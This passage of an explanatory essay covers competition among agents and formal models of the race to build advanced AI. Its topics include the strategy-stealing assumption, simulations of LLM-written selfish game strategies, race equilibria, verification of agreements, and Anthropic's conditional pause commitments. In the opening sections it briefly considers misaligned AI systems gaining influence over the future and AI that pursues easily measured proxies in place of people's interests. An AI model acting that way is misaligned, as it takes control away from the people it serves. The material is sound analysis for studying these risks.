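B could have reinvested all its income, as A did, instead of spending a fifth of it every year. After a century, it would have owned half of the total and had 131 times its original wealth to spend, rather than 50 times, but it would have had to give up its earlier spending.

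In 2019 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano called this idea the strategy-stealing assumption. The name comes from a mathematical argument that the second player can't have a winning strategy in games such as Hex, where an extra move never hurts. If the second player had one, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy. Both players would then win, which is impossible.

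Christiano applied a looser version of this to AI. Suppose people control 99% of the world's resources and AI systems with other goals control 1%. If those systems find a good way to gain influence, people can have their own AI systems do the same, so people should expect to keep about 99% of the influence over the long-term future. The two groups would differ only in how they eventually used what they had gained. Ruthless values would therefore give an agent no lasting advantage over a patient agent with better values.

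Carlsmith, in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), uses the strategy-stealing assumption to separate two problems. The first is a social dilemma, such as an arms race, which all the participants have a reason to agree to stop. The second is that competition can favour some values over others, and agents that hold the favoured values may have no reason to stop competing. Strategy-stealing would prevent the second problem, but it can fail in several ways.

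**The winning strategy may destroy what other agents want.** Carlsmith imagines "locusts" that value only growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. They might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. An agent that wants to use the galaxy for something else can't copy this strategy without giving up what it wants.

Even a small advantage in speed could matter. If two civilisations start 10 light years apart and one expands 1% faster, it can overtake the other in every direction within about 1,000 light years, a small distance in a galaxy roughly 100,000 light years across. But if both already expand at close to the speed of light, the more ruthless one gains very little by burning more resources.

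The slower civilisation might also be able to defend what it reaches first. One commenter on the talk estimated that there is about an 80% chance that space favours defenders, and that unrestrained locusts would therefore destroy about 20% of the future's expected value. The commenter also noted that the most efficient structures in space might be easy targets, in which case defence would take a lot of resources. Carlsmith concedes that choosing locusts as the rival is "a little cheat-sy", because he picked values that make copying impossible, and such values may never arise.

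**Some agents may refuse to use the winning methods.** An agent that won't lie can't copy a strategy that depends on lying. An agent that has to protect people must also spend resources on them, which its rivals don't have to do. In Critch's story, human shareholders couldn't wait and spend their profits later if the companies had already used up the drinking water.

**Values may be hard to delegate.** People can copy a fast AI system's strategy only if they have an AI system that will pursue their interests and eventually give them the proceeds. It may be easier to train a system to maximise clicks or profits, which are easy to measure, than to gain influence for people who can't follow its plans. If this difficulty lowers their growth from 5% to 4% a year, they are in B's original position, even if they spend nothing.

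**Threats may favour the reckless.** Suppose two agents each have 100, and a war would leave each with 10. One demands 50 from the other and threatens war if refused. If it cares about its absolute payoff, carrying out the threat would lose it 90, so the other may not believe it. But an agent with a rivalry weight λ of 1 cares only about its lead, which is zero with or without the war. It loses nothing by fighting, so its threat is more believable. The other agent could also commit to fighting back, but if neither gives way, both end up with 10.

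Because locusts wouldn't agree to stop, Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require limits on competition, at least from agents with such values. But he warns that the power to enforce these limits could lead to tyranny or stagnation. He also isn't certain that a world of locusts would be worthless, because they would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships and might be conscious if consciousness comes with that kind of intelligence.

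### Copying successful AI assistants

Christiano's argument is about people who copy a strategy but keep their own values. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulates people who copy the instructions that successful users give their AI assistants, so selfishness itself can spread.

The agents weren't language models making decisions as they played. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote strategies in advance and turned them into short programs. Their prompts asked for either a collective strategy, using words such as "altruistic", or a selfish one. Each model wrote 512 programs of each kind for each of three games:

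- In the public goods game, each player keeps one unit or contributes it. The contributions double, and all players share them equally.
- In the collective risk game, each player keeps one unit or gives it up. Everyone gets two units if at least half the players give theirs up.
- In the common-pool game, each player takes a smaller or larger amount from a resource that grows back. If everyone takes the larger amount when the stock is full, nothing is left to regrow.

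Each game lasted 20 rounds. The programs couldn't communicate, and they saw only how many others had cooperated, not which ones.

The simulation had 512 users, each with a model and an attitude. In each generation, every user's program played four games, and the user then compared results with another user chosen at random. The better the other user had done, the more likely the first was to copy that user's model and attitude. It didn't copy the other user's program, but drew a new one at random from the matching set. These are the averages at the end of 2,000 generations:

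| | Selfish users, groups of 4 | Selfish users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 60% | 89% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 82% | 91% | 57% | 23% |
| Common pool | 44% | 81% | 91% | 15% |

Welfare here is the players' combined payoff, where 0% is the lowest possible total and 100% the highest. The 23% in the collective risk game is no better than it would be if nobody ever gave up a unit. (That would score about 24% in a group of 64, because the worst outcome is to fall just short of the target after many players have paid.)

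Willis and colleagues think group selection probably helped the collective attitude in small groups in the public goods and common-pool games. If half the users are collective, about 1 in 16 groups of four contains only collective users. Such groups can do well enough for others to copy them, even if collective users do worse than selfish ones in mixed groups. A group of 64 would almost never consist entirely of collective users.

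But the larger groups also changed the incentives. In the public goods game, a player who contributes one unit gets back half a unit in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64, and so loses almost twice as much by contributing in the larger group. We can't tell from the experiment how much of the collapse came from the change in incentives and how much from the loss of group selection.

The selfish programs also weren't always ruthless. When Willis and colleagues made users respond more strongly to differences in payoff, the share of users choosing selfish programs rose from 44% to 88% in the small common-pool groups, but welfare rose too, from 91% to 94%. Most users had switched to Gemini's selfish programs, which preserved the resource well in small groups. Collective programs didn't guarantee high welfare either, since groups of 64 that used only Gemini's collective programs reached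 just 50% in this game.

The poor results in large groups were more robust. When Willis and colleagues made users respond less to payoffs, welfare was still between 19% and 26% in all three games. But the players could not choose their partners, build a reputation or exclude cheats, all of which can help cooperators do better.

### When cooperators outgrow accumulators

Cooperation can be a way to accumulate. Suppose agents that trade honestly with one another grow by 5% a year because each can specialise, while agents without trading partners grow by 4%. The honest traders grow at the same rate as A in the first example, and eventually own almost everything.

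Cheating can still leave an agent ahead for a while. If an agent gains an extra 10% of its wealth by cheating once and then loses its partners for good, honest traders catch up after about ten years. But if it can return under another name and cheat again every five years, it stays ahead. Excluding cheats therefore works only if others can recognise them when they return.

Competition between groups can also help cooperators. Suppose two groups have 100 members each. Cooperators help everyone in their own group, but defectors in the same group always grow slightly faster:

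| | Cooperators | Defectors | Cooperators' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, before | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Group 1, after | 144 | 38 | 79% |
| Group 2, before | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Group 2, after | 24 | 104 | 19% |
| Both groups, before | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Both groups, after | 168 | 142 | 54% |

When one of two groups has a larger share of cooperators, the cooperators' share can fall within each group but rise overall, because the group with more of them grows faster. If no new groups form, defectors eventually take over both. Cooperators keep their advantage only if new groups keep forming in which cooperators mostly meet other cooperators. Even then, cooperation within groups may not be good for outsiders, since groups can compete by fighting as well as by producing more.

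Rivals can also unite against an accumulator. Millidge (2025) argues in *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* that they do so when one agent is about to take over. If strength depends on wealth, they have to unite while they still own more in total than the accumulator does. Once A owns 72%, B and any allies own at most 28% and can no longer match it.

None of this requires cooperators to care about one another. An agent that wants only wealth will also trade honestly if cheating would leave it poorer, so honest traders may outgrow cheats without outgrowing patient accumulators. Millidge is more hopeful about values because he thinks competition produced human values. But a commenter on *When does competition lead to recognisable values* objects that a sufficiently capable AI system could work out when to cooperate without valuing friendship. Competition could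 then preserve trade and alliances but not the friendship that people value for its own sake.

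## Formal models of the race to build advanced AI

Companies and states also compete to build AI systems, and researchers have modelled this competition as a race. The players in these models are the developers and states, not AI agents, and they choose how fast to go and how careful to be. The AI system they are trying to build is both the prize and a possible cause of disaster.

### A race in which caution costs speed

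*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its system works safely with probability *s*, the winner's own level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster.

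A team gets 1 if it wins with a safe system, 1 − *e* if a rival wins with a safe system, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number *e*, called enmity, is how much worse it is for a team when a rival succeeds than when the team itself does.

The size of μ determines how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. At μ = 1, the weakest possible team matches the strongest if it takes no precautions and the strongest takes all of them. At μ = 10, skipping precautions hardly helps.

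Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, not even its own. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, two things change:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to it and a rival's win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so it gains the difference, *se*, that much more often. The gain is ε*se*/μ.
- If it would have won anyway, which has probability 1/*n*, a disaster is now more likely by ε. The loss is ε/*n*.

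In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal, so

*s* = μ/(*ne*)

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same result. With μ = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams choose a safety of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions and the chance of disaster is zero.

This race is a social dilemma. With two teams and *e* = 1, each team has a 50% chance of winning and, if it wins, a 50% chance of avoiding disaster, so its expected payoff is 0.25. If both took full precautions, each would still win half the time, and its expected payoff would be 0.5. People outside the race, who may not care which team wins, face a 50% chance of disaster and gain nothing from the teams skipping precautions.

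### Knowing where rivals stand

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster at μ = 1:

| | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
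| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak takes more risks, because it has little chance of winning otherwise. Stronger teams expect this and cut their own precautions too. With two teams and *e* = 1, each chooses a safety level equal to half its capability, so even the strongest possible team chooses a level of only 0.5.

When every team's capability is public, the risk depends on the capability gap Δ between the top two teams. If the leader's safety is *s*, the second team can overtake it only by lowering its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. Its expected payoff from letting the leader win is *s*(1 − *e*). The second team therefore lets the leader win only if *s* is at most Δ/*e*, and the leader can't go higher without being overtaken. Two random capabilities between 0 and 1 differ by 1/3 on average, so at *e* = 1 the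 leader's average safety is 1/3, which gives the 67% risk in the table.

Public information about capabilities becomes more dangerous than private information when capability matters a lot. With two teams, *e* = 1 and μ = 4, the chance of disaster is 8% if each team knows only its own capability and 23% if each also knows its rival's. Teams that know only their own capability take risks when they are weak, and weak teams rarely win. But if capabilities are public, even a very strong team has to take risks when its rival is close behind.

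### What enmity measures

At *e* = 0, a team doesn't mind who builds the system, and every team takes full precautions. At *e* = 1, a rival's safe success is worth no more to a team than a disaster. The model excludes values of *e* above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's safe success.

Unlike the rivalry weight λ, enmity depends on how the prize is divided as well as on what the players care about. A company that cares only about its own profit (λ = 0) can have an enmity of 1 without disliking its rivals, if the winner takes the whole market. If the runner-up earns half as much as the winner, the same company has an enmity of 0.5.

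A positive λ then raises enmity further. Suppose the winner gets 1, the runner-up gets 0.5 and a disaster leaves both with nothing. The relative payoffs are:

| λ | It wins | Its rival wins | Disaster | Enmity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 2 |

A player that cares only about its lead sees a shared disaster as a tie, halfway between winning and losing, so it is more dangerous than any team in Armstrong and colleagues' model. But high enmity doesn't show that a developer wants a lead for its own sake, since the way the prize is divided could also explain it.

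### When safer technology makes a race riskier

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) shows that safety research can make disaster more likely in a race to deploy a dangerous technology. In its model, two states compete for the strategic advantage of being the first to deploy the technology successfully. Each can deploy a powerful version, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait and learn more. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −*e* and a disaster costs both states 1.

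In a simplified example with invented numbers, a state with *e* = 0.6 can deploy a cautious version, which has a 5% chance of causing a disaster and leaves the rival a 45% chance of winning. The state's expected loss is then 0.05 + 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.32. A powerful version would cut the rival's chance of winning to 25%, making the expected loss 0.15 plus that version's chance of causing a disaster. The state chooses the powerful version if that chance is below 17%.

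| Chance of disaster with the powerful version | What the state deploys | Resulting chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Cautious version | 5% |
| 15% | Powerful version | 15% |
| 4% | Powerful version | 4% |

A modest safety improvement triples the risk, while a large one reduces it. The increase depends on the state having held back before the improvement. At *e* = 1, the state would deploy the powerful version at any risk below 25%, so it would already be using that version at 20%, and an improvement to 15% would make everyone safer. Stafford and colleagues likewise find that safety improvements are more likely to reduce the total risk when enmity is high.

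They also find that a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. A state waits if it is far behind or doesn't much mind losing. A hostile state that is only somewhat behind may gamble on cutting corners because that is its only chance of winning.

People behave somewhat like this in the laboratory. Domingos and Han, in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), had pairs of people play companies in a race. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which reproduces the game, a safe move advances a company by 1 and an unsafe move by 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds and nine on average, and the company that is ahead at the end wins the prize. Each unsafe move raises the chance that a company loses everything it has earned. Players who were behind chose unsafe moves more often, and players also responded to their opponent's previous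 move. The rules made unsafe moves tempting, since a player can't catch up with a safe move unless the leader stops. The risk fell only on the player who took it, and a government might behave differently if a disaster would also hit its own population.

### When regulation helps

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) also models a race in which risks fall on the team that takes them. The first team to finish wins the prize, and teams that tie share it. An unsafe team moves *q* times as fast as a safe one but loses everything with probability *p*. Teams tend to copy whichever behaviour is more successful.

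A simplified version, which ignores the smaller rewards along the way, shows when a rule would help. Divide the prize by the time a safe team takes to win it and call the result 1. Two safe teams then earn 1/2 each. Two unsafe teams finish sooner and earn (1 − *p*)*q*/2 each, so they would both do better by being safe if

*p* > 1 − 1/*q*

But an unsafe team that meets a safe one wins the whole prize and earns (1 − *p*)*q*, while the safe team gets nothing. If a team is equally likely to meet either kind, it averages 1/4 by being safe and 3(1 − *p*)*q*/4 by being unsafe. Safety pays better only if

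*p* > 1 − 1/(3*q*)

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) gives the same two thresholds for races that end soon. If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between these thresholds, the teams would be better off if they were all safe, but competition favours unsafe development, so a rule requiring safety helps them. Above 78%, they don't need the rule because competition already favours safety. Below 33%, the rule hurts them because the faster race is worth the risk for them.

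That last conclusion holds only if collective welfare means the combined payoff of the teams. If a failed project also harms bystanders, a rule could be worthwhile at a much lower risk. If customers gain a lot from getting the technology early, the risk would have to be higher to justify a rule.

### When winning isn't worth the risk

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, question whether a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, is a prisoner's dilemma at all. They accept the usual case for racing, in which the first state to build such a system gains a decisive military advantage. Then they argue that the same assumption makes racing dangerous even for the winner:

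- Rivals that expect to lose their nuclear deterrent have a reason to attack the project before it is finished.
- A system powerful enough to overcome a rival's armed forces would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it.
- Whoever controlled the system could overthrow the government at home.

They illustrate the choice with these payoffs, listing the United States first:

| | China holds back | China races |
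|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| United States races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a stag hunt, which the paper calls a trust dilemma. Each state wants to race only if it expects the other to race. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 1/9 chance that the other will too, so it needs very little trust.

The result depends on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. If that payoff were 11, each state would race whatever the other did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. A strong enough rivalry has the same effect, because above λ = 0.8 a state would rather win alone than have both states hold back. Katzke and Futerman give good reasons to think that winning would be dangerous, but they don't estimate how dangerous, and a government that is confident it can control its own system may rank the outcomes differently.

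Even a state that fears the technology may race if it doesn't trust its rival. In one example, the United States estimates a 10% chance of losing control of its own system and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If it regards both outcomes as equally bad, it races. An agreement that cut the chance of China building one to below 10% would reverse the decision.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about a similar race, in which the first side to deploy gains an advantage but a disaster would hit both sides. Suppose deploying first is worth 10 and carries a 20% chance of a disaster in which each side loses 100. If A deploys, its expected value is 10 − 20 = −10. If it waits and B deploys, its expected value is −20, so A deploys. If each side would lose 1,000 instead, A's expected value is −190 if it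 deploys and −200 if it waits and B deploys, so A still deploys. The size of the disaster doesn't change A's choice because A faces the same risk either way.

It cancels out only because A expects B to deploy with the same risk. If A were sure that B would wait, A would wait too, since a payoff of 0 is better than −10. The two papers therefore differ less in the payoffs than in what rivals will expect of each other.

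*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) first and divide limited resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, the firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. Dividing the same total resources among more firms also shifts resources from safety to speed and makes a catastrophe more likely. The main assumption behind these results is that speed and safety draw on the same resources, so a firm can't increase one without cutting the other.

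### Races without a finishing line

Unlike the races above, which all have a winner, the race in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) has no final prize. Two firms earn profits continuously, and each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. Safety research advances at a steady pace. Disaster is possible whenever the leading firm is ahead of what that research has made safe, and it would end both firms' profits. The firms can watch each other and change speed at any time.

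Suppose a year of development at full speed raises a firm's profit by about 20% and lowers its rival's by about 10%, and safety research advances half as fast as full-speed development. A firm that keeps pace with safety research gives up half a year of progress every year. If it slows down alone, it loses about 10 percentage points of profit growth a year. If both firms slow down, each loses only about 5 points, because its rival's slower progress takes 5 points less from its profit.

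If the risk from racing is a constant rate per year, these figures separate three cases:

| Risk of disaster while racing | What the firms can sustain in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Only racing |
| Between 5% and 10% | Either racing or keeping pace with safety |
| Above 10% | Keeping pace, but not racing regardless of risk |

In the middle case, both firms prefer the slower pace, but neither wants to slow down if its rival will race regardless. Faster safety research lowers both limits, because firms then give up less by matching its speed.

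In the first case, the firms earn more by racing together, so they face no dilemma, but the race could still be terrible for everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits as the cost of a disaster, and note that firms would find it easier to slow down if they also cared about wider losses.

Information about a rival helps firms hold back here, nearly the opposite of its effect in Armstrong and colleagues' race. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can hide a new AI model until they release it. A firm can then race in secret and build a lead before its rival responds, so in the middle range of risk the firms can sustain the slower pace only if the rival can respond soon enough. An outside evaluator who reports on unreleased AI models would therefore help. In another of their formal models, from *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a firm that stops can't restart. Fast monitoring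 limits how far that race goes too, because a firm gains little by continuing if it soon becomes known that its rival has stopped.

The models differ because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their level of safety only once, so learning that a rival is close can only lead them to take fewer precautions. Firms that choose repeatedly can also use this information to reward restraint or respond to cheating, as players do in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

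*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to estimate how much competition speeds up development. In its model, three labs choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe destroys what every lab has at stake. When the labs race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering for AI research to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 4%.

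These figures illustrate a scenario and don't measure a real risk. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research, which largely explains why the contest accounts for so much of the haste. By his formula, the labs would have to cut that share to less than 0.1% to stretch the period to 69 months. If they cut it to 25%, the period would last only 22 months, because computing power keeps growing.

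The benefit of going slowly also depends on assuming that safety researchers use the extra time well. If the labs learned nothing during a delay, it would add months of exposure to systems that are already dangerous.

### Prizes, cheaper safety and careful leaders

Most of these models give the winner everything or nearly everything, but real markets often don't work that way. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticises existing models for focusing on winner-takes-all races. It suggests studying shared safety work and proposals such as the Windfall Clause, which would distribute extraordinary AI profits more widely.

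In Armstrong and colleagues' model, sharing the prize with the losers lowers enmity. With no information and μ = 1, two teams take full precautions if the runner-up gets at least half as much as the winner, while five teams do so only if each loser gets at least 80% as much. If the winner instead has to give half its profits to the public and the losers still get nothing, enmity stays at 1, because the winner's prize is smaller but losing is still as bad as a disaster (unless a disaster harms a team beyond the loss of the prize). A winner with overwhelming power might break a promise to share, so sharing seems more useful among companies under one legal system than among rival states.

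Safety may also slow teams down less than the models assume. Customers prefer reliable systems, and some safety work makes a system better at its job. If a unit of safety lowers a team's score by only half a unit, equilibrium safety doubles. At *e* = 1 and without information, this lowers the chance of disaster from 50% to zero for two teams and from 80% to 60% for five. But teams already have a reason to do safety work that makes them faster, so the race mainly affects the precautions that slow them down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a company that delays a release for more testing and risks losing customers to less cautious competitors.

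A careful developer with a large enough lead could spend it on safety. In the public-information version of Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader can take full precautions if its lead is at least *e*. At μ = 1 and *e* = 0.5, the leader is that far ahead 25% of the time with two teams but only 3% of the time with five. At *e* = 1, it practically never is. A careful developer that tries to build such a lead also puts more pressure on everyone else.

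A lab that slows down on its own can still help if doing so changes what its rivals do. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader sometimes waits for its rival to catch up, after which both keep pace with safety research. The leader waits only if the rival will slow down too and safety research isn't too far behind. In Gan's model, when one lab slows down, its rivals only partly follow, and this achieves much less than a rule for all labs.

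### Agreements and verification

Whether an agreement holds depends on how much a state can gain by breaking it first. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models the state's decision as a choice between a better chance of winning and the lower risk of catastrophe under the agreement. In this model, the most stable agreement is the one where breaking it first adds the least to a state's chance of winning.

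Suppose an agreement lowers the chance of disaster from 30% to 10%, and each of two states has an even chance of succeeding first. With Armstrong and colleagues' payoffs and enmity *e* = 1, keeping the agreement is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Breaking it restarts the race and is worth 0.7 times the defector's chance of winning, so breaking it is the better choice only if that chance is above 64%. At *e* = 0.5, the threshold rises to 93%. Lower enmity therefore makes the same agreement much more stable, even without better inspections.

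Inspections help by reducing what a defector can gain before others respond. Katzke and Futerman argue that inspections needn't be perfect, since states in a trust dilemma want to keep the agreement as long as they think the other side probably will. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state would cheat whenever it expected to get away with it.

But inspectors who see enough to confirm that a state is complying may also learn things that threaten its security. Katzke and Futerman draw on earlier work on arms control, which found that agreements work best when inspectors can easily tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones and when the technology isn't spread throughout the economy. AI in general meets neither condition, but they think a project to build superintelligence would meet both, because it would need enormous data centres that are hard to hide. They acknowledge that this could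 change if developers learned to train such systems on scattered or much smaller clusters of computers.

States could also rely on threats. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) discusses a proposal called mutual assured AI malfunction, in which states sabotage any rival project that aims at superintelligence. This would slow everyone down without requiring trust. But it could lead to military escalation, and if projects became resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, missile strikes would be the only threat left.

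In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) analyse a pact in which the state that is behind gives up a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can be self-enforcing because each side would lose something by ending it. But when being first is very valuable, the pact works only for some sizes of the gap between the two states.

Any of these agreements can become harder to keep over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) applies Gan's model of AI progress to restraint between countries. In that model, computing power doubles every six months even while capability research is paused. By Gan's formulas, work that would have taken a developer 18 months at the start could take about 11 months after a one-year pause and about six and a half months after a two-year pause. Safety research would have advanced during the pause, so a developer that broke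 the agreement might build a less dangerous system, but inspectors would have much less time to detect the violation.

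## What governments and AI developers count as winning

Most race models start from a prize, usually being first to deploy a powerful AI system. Governments and developers use "winning" to mean several different prizes, often without saying which. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's claim from September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which doesn't specify what winning AI means. The choice of prize matters because only one side can win some of them, while everyone can win or lose others together.

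| What counts as winning | Must one side's gain be another's loss? | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Being first to a very capable system | Yes for first place, but not for the benefits | Speed, secrecy and skipping precautions |
| The largest market share | Yes, since shares always add up to 100% | Low prices, exclusive deals and shutting rivals out |
| The widest adoption | No, if each country counts use at home | Cheap, useful and reliable systems |
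| A military lead | Yes for the lead, though an arms race can make both sides poorer | Fielding weapons quickly and holding rivals back |
| Control of technical standards | Only in part | Getting in early and winning over allies |
| A safe outcome for all | No | Shared safety research, inspections and patience |

A company that aims for the largest possible market share can do worse by that measure while its sales grow. Suppose it has 60% of a $100 billion market. If the market triples and its share falls to 40%, its sales double from $60 billion to $120 billion.

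Standards are a mixed case. Suppose two countries each choose between standard A, which suits the first country's companies, and standard B, which suits the second's. The first country's payoff comes first:

| | Second picks A | Second picks B |
|---|---|---|
| First picks A | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| First picks B | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Both countries prefer either shared standard to none, so they have a reason to agree even though they favor different ones. But if the first country accepts B, its relative payoff is 2 − 3λ, compared with 0 if they fail to agree. If the rivalry weight λ is above 2/3, it prefers no shared standard to its rival's.

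Some analysts think that being first matters less than using AI well. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* notes that in 2025 the leading model in Cursor, a coding tool, changed nearly every month. Chinese models launched around Lunar New Year came within a few percent of the leading American ones at about a tenth of the price. If models are that easy to match, the advantage goes to the country that uses them across its economy. A commentary in The Cipher Brief similarly argues that the decisive advantage in war may go to whoever fields AI-enabled systems fastest, rather than whoever trains the best model.

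These arguments are based on the models companies sell today. People who want to race expect a future system to improve itself so quickly that nobody else can catch up, and today's close competition is only weak evidence against that.

Writers for Lawfare object that a race needs a finish line and AI competition has none, and a Lowy Institute article raises the same doubt. If they are right, the competition is more like Fudenberg and Koh's race without a final prize, in which rivals can sometimes keep holding back.

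### What Washington and Beijing are trying to win

In July 2025 the Trump administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. The White House called achieving "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance a national security imperative. *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) describes the policy as seeking American supremacy in a race with China. Dominance is relative, so equal progress by both countries wouldn't count as winning.

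The plan's policies are less clearly zero-sum than its title. White & Case's *White House Unveils Comprehensive AI Strategy* lists its three pillars as accelerating innovation, building infrastructure, and leading in international diplomacy and security. A government that cared only about its own prosperity, and not about beating rivals, might also build data centres and fund research. The Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race* criticises the plan for treating innovation as a zero-sum game, which is a fairer criticism of the plan's language than of some of its policies.

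American officials have also defined winning in different ways. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, some members of the Biden administration came to believe that AGI was close and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. They tried to slow China by restricting its access to advanced chips. In 2024 a congressional commission went further and recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

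The Trump administration at first seemed more sceptical about AGI. In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, an article for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that the administration put more weight on keeping American chips, models and software pre-eminent worldwide. That goal is closer to winning market share than to reaching AGI first.

The difference between these goals may explain why the United States has repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues cite this as a sign that the US government hasn't consistently tried to race. A government that wanted to reach superintelligence first would have good reason to keep those chips from its main rival, but one that wanted the world to depend on American technology might allow their sale.

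Trump downplayed calls for a slowdown in September 2026, which fits the race models better. Rendall and colleagues count his administration among the critics of regulation who cite the risk of losing ground to competitors. A month earlier, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had written of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Slowing a rival doesn't improve one's own technology, so this goal makes most sense if the lead itself is valuable. However, slowing rivals could also bring an American company more customers, and people who dislike regulation for other reasons can use foreign competition as an argument against it.

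Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that Chinese policy puts long-term development first and that China doesn't appear to be racing towards AGI. He describes the real race to AGI as mainly between American companies, in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). Rendall and colleagues largely agree. They see neither the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race nor public statements from China suggesting that it is trying to reach superintelligence first.

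This evidence has gaps, since a government trying to win in secret wouldn't announce it. Rendall and colleagues also cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. China has had competitive goals for years. *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) mentioned its ambition to lead the world in AI as one of the real changes behind the talk of a race.

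If the race is mostly between American companies, a single government could make rules for nearly all of them, which would be much easier than negotiating a treaty. But China could overtake companies that slowed down even if it wasn't trying to win, because a rival only a few months behind can catch up by continuing at its usual pace.

### A promise to pause that depends on being ahead

Anthropic takes its position in the race into account in its safety policy. Its original 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy set out the precautions required at each level of AI capability. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes an early commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's precautions fell behind. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund also say the old policy included a commitment to pause.

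Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), effective in February, replaced this with commitments that depend on competitors. The July revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), applies them to "highly capable" models, which roughly means models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or that have helped double the pace of AI progress by automating research.

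If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it promises to delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise holds only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If the race is close, Anthropic promises to match its competitors' precautions and delay if necessary, but only if it has strong evidence that all of them can make a similarly strong argument for safety.

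| | All close competitors are demonstrably careful | At least one is careless, or Anthropic can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | (No close competitors) | (No close competitors) |
| The race is close | Delays if needed to match them | No promise to delay |

Anthropic promises to delay if it is clearly ahead, regardless of what competitors further behind are doing. The policy doesn't cover a close race with a careless or secretive rival, which is also when a developer is under the most pressure to cut corners.

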